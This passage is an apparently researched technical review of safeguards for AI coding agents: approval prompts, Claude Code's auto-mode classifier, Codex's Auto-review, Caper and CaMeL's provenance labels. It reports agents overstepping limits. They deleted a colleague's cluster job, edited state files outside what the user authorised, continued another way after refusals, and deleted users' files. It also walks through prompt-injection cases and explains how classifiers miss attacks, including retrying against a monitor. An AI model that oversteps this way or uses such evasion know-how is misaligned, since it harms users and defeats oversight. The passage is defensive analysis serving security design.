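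| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A client that stopped a command whenever the tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier would have stopped alone, but catching them would have required showing the testers every prompt in 1,053 sessions.

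If the testers and the classifier had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, rather than six. Both probably tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those commands looked less dangerous.

Suppose a client asks the user about each command the classifier blocks, and runs the command if the user approves. If users approved as readily as these testers did, the client would stop only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both the classifier and the tester rejected. Real users might do better, because they would see fewer prompts and know that each command had already failed a check. The experiment did not test this arrangement, so it shows only that a person who reviews every command adds little to this classifier.

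It also leaves out false alarms. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked during the study. A rule that stops a command if either the tester or the classifier rejects it would have the false positives of both.

### Limits of the result

The testers worked in temporary environments rather than their own codebases, so they could reasonably assume that nothing there mattered. A developer at work might recognise the name of their company's production database in a command, and would have something to lose if it ran. The refusal rate was therefore probably lower than it would be in real work, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made testers refuse more often.

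The experiment also tested only one kind of event, an obviously dangerous command. Many harmful tool calls look ordinary. In the tool-poisoning attacks that changed an email's recipient, the only thing wrong with the call was that the user had named someone else. To notice, a person would have to remember the right address and compare it with the one in the call, so the refusal rate for such calls could be lower still. The classifier's 89% may not apply to these calls either.

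Anthropic makes the classifier and had a commercial reason to publish a favourable comparison. The choice of commands also affects the result, because any classifier scores well on the kinds of danger its developers had in mind. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found that the classifier missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported. These problems do not affect the 13.6% found for people, which does not depend on how good the classifier is.

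Commenting on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which the classifier decided. These users were working on their own projects, but they had chosen their own settings, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use.

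### Two independent experiments

People did better in two studies by researchers outside the company. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused actions that an agent proposed in office tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Some of the assistant's actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

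| Experiment | Bad requests each person saw | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The people and tasks differed, so the table can't establish a cause. But people who see a bad request every second or third time have good reason to watch for the next one. Bad requests are rare in ordinary use, where Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk. The rates of 45.0% and 59.6% are therefore probably too optimistic for real agents.

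Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten, including all seven bad ones, to the person. These participants blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, slightly less than those who reviewed all 18. Sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so there was little fatigue to relieve, but the result suggests that cutting prompts is not enough to make people read the remaining ones well.

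The other group set rules in advance. For each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. The group blocked only 39.6% of 245 bad actions. Of the 148 that ran, 133 did so because the participant had approved a prompt. Yan had recruited some of the group's members separately, and a few of the "bad" actions were mild. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it did.

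Another experiment, which did not rely on approval prompts, tested whether people notice that an agent is working against them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of CVs, with an agent that an attacker had manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, apparently because people took them as a sign of openness. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the work and be easy to verify.

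### Approvals in everyday use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Claude Code can present a list of intended steps before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. This suggests that they read a plan and form an opinion about it. It doesn't show that they detect dangerous plans, because a user may simply prefer another approach.

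Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that permanently allows some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

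Surveys show a similar pattern. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so actual review is probably less careful than these figures suggest.

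Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, the figure was still 61%. The most common type was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which includes MCP calls; 36% often approved it without close review.

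Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. A client developer should therefore not expect a training course or a general warning to solve the problem.

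Something similar may happen when people review finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents on GitHub over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and they wrote fewer comments. The agents may also have improved during that time, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

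Experienced users seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber describes another Anthropic study, in which newcomers let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Interrupting works well when the agent is editing a file that the user can restore, but it can't undo an email that the agent has already sent.

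### When to ask

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically took 33 seconds to answer the most effective prompt. A session might have 60 tool calls, of which three send something outside the company and the rest search or edit files that the user can restore. Answering prompts for all 60 would take 33 minutes at that speed, and few people would keep it up. Prompting only for the three would reduce the time to less than two minutes.

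The client should therefore ask users to approve only calls that are hard to reverse or that affect other people, such as payments, permanent deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to access rights. It has to check the arguments as well as the tool, because the same email tool can send a message to a colleague or to a stranger. The client cannot rely on the server's "read-only" label. It needs automatic limits for the remaining calls, such as an allowlist of destinations.

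Existing products often offer less choice than this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Users of the commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could not inspect or control.

Narrow permanent permissions can safely reduce prompts. "Always allow email to `maria@example.com`" removes a repetitive question, while "always allow `send_email`" also removes the only check on the recipient. A client should not create permanent permissions automatically after a run of approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference.

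### What to show

Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, each with 20 people. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are correct, so nothing in the call reveals the problem.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
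|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging it around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, that arrangement differed from the log by 7.9 percentage points, but the interval includes zero. The extra information also made people refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

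For the invoice example, a client could combine these elements like this:

```text
send_file, on the server mail.example.com
To:          auditor@example.com
File:        report.csv, made from raw invoice rows
You asked:   "Send the auditor summary totals only"
Undo:        not possible after sending
```

The line on undoing follows a recommendation by Salerno and colleagues, whose participants cared about what could go wrong and whether they could reverse it. The client can copy the recipient and file name from the call, but to describe the file's contents, it needs software that has recorded where they came from. Such software also makes mistakes. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, and a prompt based on its record would have omitted the warning sign for some of the 13 it missed. If the record is incomplete, the client should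 state in the prompt that the origin is unknown.

Exact arguments can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for instance, lets whatever code is in that script run. To inform the user, the client would have to show the code or first run it in a sandbox.

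The approval should apply only to the call the user saw. If the recipient or any other argument changes afterwards, the client has to ask again.

### Approving a plan

Where possible, a client can ask the user to approve a group of calls at once. A plan such as "read the twelve invoices, calculate the totals, send them to the auditor" requires one decision instead of 14, and the user can compare it directly with what they wanted. If the model writes the plan before it reads any invoice, an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot have influenced the plan.

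A plan may not yet contain the exact text of the email or the name of the attached file, so the client should still show the final message before sending it. The client also has to enforce the plan in code. If the agent later tries to email an address the user did not approve, the client should stop the call and ask them.

Clients need to handle refusals with the same care. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether it was still keeping to the limits he had set. A client could let users refuse either a single call or the aim behind it. If a user refused the aim when an agent asked to open a password file, the refusal would also cover other attempts to get the passwords. The client would need a model or a carefully written rule to recognise those attempts.

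After its experiment, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. A company that relies on this review should keep it separate from routine prompts, for example by having a second engineer read the exact change before anyone can apply it.

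## Automated checks on results and calls: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode has two checks. One is the classifier that caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The other is a probe that scans tool results before the model reads them.

### The probe

The probe runs on Anthropic's servers and scans text from files, web pages, shell commands and outside tools. If a passage looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the agent still receives the whole result, but the probe adds a warning to the context to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

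The warning is milder than the error message that Chrome for Developers recommends, and it does less damage when the probe flags harmless content. A user who asks for a summary of an article about prompt injection, for example, still gets one. But the protection then depends on the model following the warning. The error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 are for the classifier, with no separate figure for the probe.

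### The classifier

The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It works in two stages:

1. The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls and the proposed call. It answers with a single token, to block or to allow, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs.
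2. If it would block the call, it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully first. This second answer decides.

Most calls need only the first stage, which is quick and uses little compute. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's computation.

The client removes the agent's messages and all tool results from the classifier's input. The agent's messages could mislead the classifier, for example by stating that the user had already approved a deletion. A stranger's instructions usually enter the conversation through tool results, so removing those results prevents an injection that has misled the agent from reaching the classifier directly.

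The classifier can often judge a call without seeing the tool results. Suppose text on a web page leads the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier never reads the page, but it can detect that the call sends passwords to an address the user did not mention.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

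### "Cancel my job"

Withholding results has a cost, which one of Anthropic's own incidents illustrates. A user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched a cluster, a group of shared computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Suppose its call named job `abc123`. The agent could have arrived at that value in several ways:

| Origin of `abc123` | Should the call run? | What the classifier can compare |
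|---|---|---|
| The cluster listed one job under the user's name | Yes | "cancel my job" and a call to cancel `abc123` |
| The cluster listed several jobs, and the agent chose a colleague's | No | The same |
| The model invented the value | No | The same |

The classifier cannot distinguish a value the agent looked up from one it made up. Auto mode is designed to block the call because the user never named that job. This protects the colleague's work, but even when the agent has found the right job, it also stops the agent until the user names it.

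A client can give the classifier some of the missing facts without passing on the results themselves. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks the repository and tells the classifier whether there are any. Developers can do something similar for other tools with a program that runs after a tool call and attaches a note for the classifier.

For the job on the cluster, the program could look up the owner and write "owned by the current user". The note should contain only facts that the program has established. If the program copied in the job's description, which anyone might have written, an injected instruction could reach the classifier. CaMeL takes a more general approach and tracks where each value came from.

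### Which calls reach the classifier

Claude Code decides what to do with a call in a fixed order, and the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules can allow a call, refuse it or require a prompt. A fixed allowlist also lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, apart from edits to certain protected files.
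3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to MCP servers.

Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers make them constantly and can review them later through version control.

Auto mode checks the user's rules before the classifier, so a careless rule can let a call bypass the classifier. It ignores rules that would allow any program to run, but it keeps narrower ones, such as a rule that always allows an email tool. An MCP server can mark a tool as requiring the user's attention, and Claude Code then shows a prompt even if a rule allows the tool. The client can safely follow this label from an untrusted server, because a false label only causes an unnecessary prompt.

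Some of the classifier's own rules are absolute, and the one built-in absolute rule forbids exfiltration. Other rules block an action unless the user asks for that exact action. Anthropic's example is a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise one, but "force-push this branch" does.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks a call, so a limit can disappear when the client shortens a long conversation. To guarantee a limit, the user has to write a rule that refuses the call before it reaches the classifier.

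### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. A mistaken refusal therefore usually requires one extra attempt and does not end the session.

After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

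This limit matters because every new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of dangerous calls and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes three attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower because attempts at the same goal tend to be similar, but it would still rise with the number of attempts.

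Nobody can approve calls when Claude Code runs unattended. In March, it ended the run when it reached the limit on refusals. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that the agent keeps working, though the refused action stays blocked. An overnight task can therefore continue after a few mistaken refusals, but the agent can now keep trying without limit unless the developer sets a cap.

### Error rates in March 2026

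Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary calls by its own staff, on real actions that had gone too far, and on artificial attempts to send out private data. For the ordinary calls, the error is the false positive rate, the share of harmless calls blocked. For the others, it is the false negative rate, the share of dangerous calls let through. The counts in brackets follow from the percentages:

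| Test set | Calls | Type of error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls | 10,000 | False positive | 8.5% (850) | 0.4% (40) |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | False negative | 6.6% (3 or 4) | 17% (9) |
| Synthetic exfiltration | 1,000 | False negative | 1.8% (18) | 5.7% (57) |

The second stage saved the staff from about 810 mistaken refusals, but it also let through five or six more of the overreaching actions and 39 more of the exfiltration attempts.

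In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it might have treated a request to "clean up" a proposed change as approval for a force-push the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

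The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, nine of which were missed. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

As with the scanner for poisoned tool definitions, most alarms may be false if dangerous cases are rare. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of 10,000 calls the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocked calls would be harmless.

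### Ambiguous requests

The independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* focused on requests like "cancel my job". In April 2026, the researchers gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks of varying vagueness, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files. Each task had a definite list of items the user had authorised the agent to change, and similar items it had to leave alone.

The agent took 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 affected items outside the user's authorisation. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, or 81.0%. The classifier never judged 51 of the 142 because each was an edit to a file inside the project. It judged the other 91 and let through 64 of them, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it judged.

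When agents could not find the usual command, they edited the project files that recorded the state of the jobs and stored data. They were not trying to avoid the classifier. A client that exempts file edits from checks because version control can undo them should still check edits to files that control something outside the project.

The researchers say their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side. They also tested only one model, and Anthropic has changed auto mode since. Still, the result fits the classifier's lack of information from the cluster, which it would need to know whether a job belongs to the user.

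### Apollo Research's test

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial failures and attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic advice and some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved changes. The client can look up these facts itself, so the classifier can use them without reading tool results.

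Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making its changes, so Apollo also used a separate set that it had kept from Anthropic. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the miss rate on this set also started at 12%, it fell to about 8%, which would mean most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic does not report whether the changes also caused more mistaken refusals.

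Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists, among the open design questions, how much a monitor should see. A monitor without enough context cannot make a good decision, but more context costs more money, takes more time, and can contain injections.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, takes a different approach. It normally works in a sandbox without network access. When Codex asks to do something the sandbox forbids, such as contacting a website, its Auto-review feature has a second agent review the request in place of the user. Auto-review also covers calls to MCP tools that require approval, but it does not check what Codex does inside the sandbox.

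*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer the other 720 requests. The reviewer instead approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

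According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives tool results and can look up missing information itself. It could therefore check that the cluster had listed only one job under the user's name. But a hostile instruction in a tool result can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Calls that no rule or exemption has settled | Requests that need approval, mainly to leave the sandbox |
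| Reads tool results | No | Yes |
| Reads the agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user; an unattended run continues | Stops the agent's current turn |

OpenAI tested the reviewer mostly on artificial cases. It missed 9.7% of overreaching actions and 0.7% of prompt injections meant to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The miss rate for injections was 9.8% when deletions and data tampering were included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious. OpenAI's cases differ from Anthropic's, so the figures do not show which product is safer.

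The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, so it rarely interrupts people over something they would have allowed. But testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands too, so agreement with people's approvals is weak evidence of safety.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In tests, attackers sometimes misled it into approving commands. It also cannot stop damage inside the sandbox, such as the agent deleting a file it has permission to change.

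Running with both the sandbox and Auto-review off seems to be riskier. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most commonly, these users had turned off both protections and given Codex full access. Sottiaux did not give the number of sessions in each mode, so the reports do not show how much the protections reduce the risk.

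### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of private data.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% (0 of 720 for each model) |
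| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

The Claude models did almost as well without auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test is good evidence about the models but shows little about what the probe and the classifier add. It shows more about the protections in Codex, since GPT-5.6 Sol was about a third as likely to fail with the sandbox and Auto-review as with full access.

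The comparison between the two companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models faced attacks designed for that model. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the test. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) reports that a release on 5 August gave Auto-review safer default settings for models with advanced hacking abilities.

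### What zero out of 720 can show

The true success rate may be above zero even if no attempt succeeded. If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often use the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5% as an upper limit. With 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.4%.

But the 720 attempts were not independent, because they consisted of ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. A model that ignores an instruction on a particular web page once will probably ignore it again. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the last nine would add no information. The calculation would then use 72 attempts, and the upper limit would be about 4.1%, ten times as high:

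| Assumption | Attempts that count | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs are independent | 720 | 0.4% |
| Runs of the same scenario always agree | 72 | 4.1% |

The truth is probably in between. Testing three models does not solve the problem, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. Codex's 42 successes are similarly uncertain, because they could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42.

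Even the 4.1% applies only to attacks like those in the test. A real attacker does not pick scenarios at random and can keep trying until something works. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 the researcher Rehberger successfully attacked Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs with each of three configurations. This does not contradict the earlier zero, because an attack can be rare among all possible attacks and still work most of the time for someone who has found it.

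### When the command does not reveal the effect

A classifier can also fail when there is no injection. Like a person who approves `python3 setup.py`, it may be unable to predict what the code behind a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete temporary files and rebuild a program but in some projects could also delete the source code.

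The Caper system runs the command in a sandbox before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a copy of the sandbox and turns off network access, then records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads and which addresses it tries to contact. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the client keeps the changes and gives the agent the command's output. Otherwise, the client restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

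The researchers compared Caper with auto mode in October 2026, using two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 coding tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work causes harm. The other set has 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked for also damages a file. Each of these tasks has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Both systems ran inside Claude Code, with the same models as agent and reviewer:

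| | Auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Tasks with a damaging tool that ended in harm | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| Harmless twins blocked | 3.9% | 2.0% |

Stricter instructions would not close this gap. In a version outside Claude Code, a reviewer that read the conversation but not the effects allowed harm in 17.6% of the tasks with a damaging tool and blocked 61.8% of the matching harmless tasks. When the reviewer was also given the report of effects, these rates fell to 7.8% and 1.0%.

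The researchers replaced Anthropic's classifier model with GPT-5.6 Luna and used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the auto mode figures do not describe the product as most people use it. They also ran each task only once. Caper works only for shell commands whose effects stay in the sandbox, which excludes actions a client cannot undo, such as sending an email through a remote MCP server.

### Imperfect layers

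A low error rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may be too optimistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original reports gave attack success rates near zero. The study did not include auto mode, but the probe and the classifier are also trained models, and Anthropic's published tests do not rule out the same weakness.

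Anthropic replies that the classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". An injection has to get past the probe, lead the agent to make a harmful call, and then get that call past the classifier. Suppose 50 of 1,000 injections get past the probe and lead the agent to make a harmful call. If the classifier missed 5.7% of those calls, as it did in the exfiltration test, about three would run.

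That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If the injections that mislead the agent also tend to produce ordinary-looking calls, many more than three of the 50 could run, and an attacker would try to find such injections. Withholding tool results from the classifier makes a shared failure less likely, because the injected text can influence the classifier only through the call. It does not help if the call looks like something the user wanted.

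The argument for layered checks is strongest when the alternative is no check, which many Claude Code users had chosen. It is weaker for a call that must never run, such as one that deletes a production database. For such calls, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier receives the call.

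## Tracking where each argument came from: CaMeL

In the "cancel my job" example, auto mode's classifier could not determine where the agent had got the job number `abc123`. A client can make this information available by recording where each value came from as the agent works. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, keeps this record for every value and checks it before each tool call. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

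### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL extends the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the pattern divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and has access to tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. In CaMeL, they work together like this:

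1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format.
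4. The interpreter stores the value in a variable for later steps. The privileged model does not see it.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, but it can change the value that the quarantined model returns. The original pattern did not prevent this. If the value is the recipient of a confidential document, an attacker can change it so that the program sends the document to them.

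CaMeL closes this gap with labels, which its designers call capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a label as a record of a value's sources and who may read it. Each tool has a policy, a Python function that receives the proposed call and its arguments' labels. The policy returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason, and the interpreter makes the call only if the policy returns "allow".

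### How labels combine

A program constantly makes new values out of old ones, for example by putting a name into a sentence, so the interpreter needs a rule for labelling the results. The standard rule comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. If a program makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then:

- sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

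The value *z* takes the sources of both *x* and *y* because anyone who could alter either one could have influenced *z*. Only people allowed to read both *x* and *y* may read *z*, because it may reveal something about each. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which A, B and C may read one value, B, C and D may read another, and only B and C may read the combination. The paper states the rule for Microsoft's system FIDES, with possible writers in place of sources, but it applies equally well to CaMeL's labels.

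In FIDES, a tool result also inherits the labels of the tool's arguments, because the arguments helped determine what the tool returned. Labels therefore become more restrictive as a program runs. One untrusted word makes a whole paragraph untrusted, even if the word is harmless.

### Sending Bob a document

In the CaMeL paper's example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain his address and the document's name. The privileged model might write this program:

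```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the user, Bob and a colleague called Carla can all read and edit the notes, while only the user and Bob may read the document. The user's request counts as trusted and public. The rule above then gives these labels:

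| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | User, notes file | User, Bob, Carla |
| `title` | User, notes file | User, Bob, Carla |
| `address` | User, notes file | User, Bob, Carla |
| `document` | User, notes file, drive | User, Bob |

The notes file is a source of `document` because the title in the notes decided which file the tool fetched.

The outcome depends on the policy for `send_email`. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two conditions that suit this case. The call may run if every recipient is already allowed to read what it sends, or if only trusted sources determined the call, which here means that the user chose both the recipient and the file.

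| Situation | Recipient | Who may read the document | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes are honest | `bob@example.com` | User, Bob | Allow |
| Someone planted another address in the notes | `bob@example.net` | User, Bob | Deny |
| The notes are honest, but the user never shared the document | `bob@example.com` | User | Deny |
| The user typed the address and the title | `bob@example.com` | User | Allow |

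If the notes haven't been tampered with, the email is sent without a prompt, even though the address came from an untrusted file. If an attacker has planted an address in them, the program is the same and the quarantined model may have copied the address correctly, but the new recipient has no right to read the document.

After a denial, the application can end the task or ask the user to approve the call, as Willison suggests for unknown addresses. If the agent is running unattended, it has to stop. The policy has the same facts in the second and third situations, because in both the recipient comes from the notes and isn't permitted to read the document. Only the user knows which address is Bob's. The application can help by showing in the approval prompt that the address came from the meeting notes, which a client without labels could not do reliably.

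The policy has to check the file as well as the recipient. If the user typed Bob's address but the file's title came from the notes, someone could plant the title of a private contract there. A policy that checked only the recipient would let the contract go to Bob. The policy above denies the call because the choice of file depended on the notes and Bob isn't allowed to read that file.

### What the guarantee covers

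*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central property control-flow integrity. This means that the agent can make only the sequences of tool calls that its program allows, and only trusted information shapes the program. Untrusted text can still determine which branch the program takes. If the program sends a reminder whenever the notes mention a deadline, anyone who can edit the notes can trigger the reminder, but they cannot make the agent send a payment instead.

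This would have stopped Invariant Labs' GitHub attack. A program written from the user's request alone would have fetched and summarised the open issues, with no step that read a private repository or opened a pull request.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools themselves are trustworthy. CaMeL therefore does not protect against tool poisoning, because the privileged model reads the poisoned definition before it writes the program.

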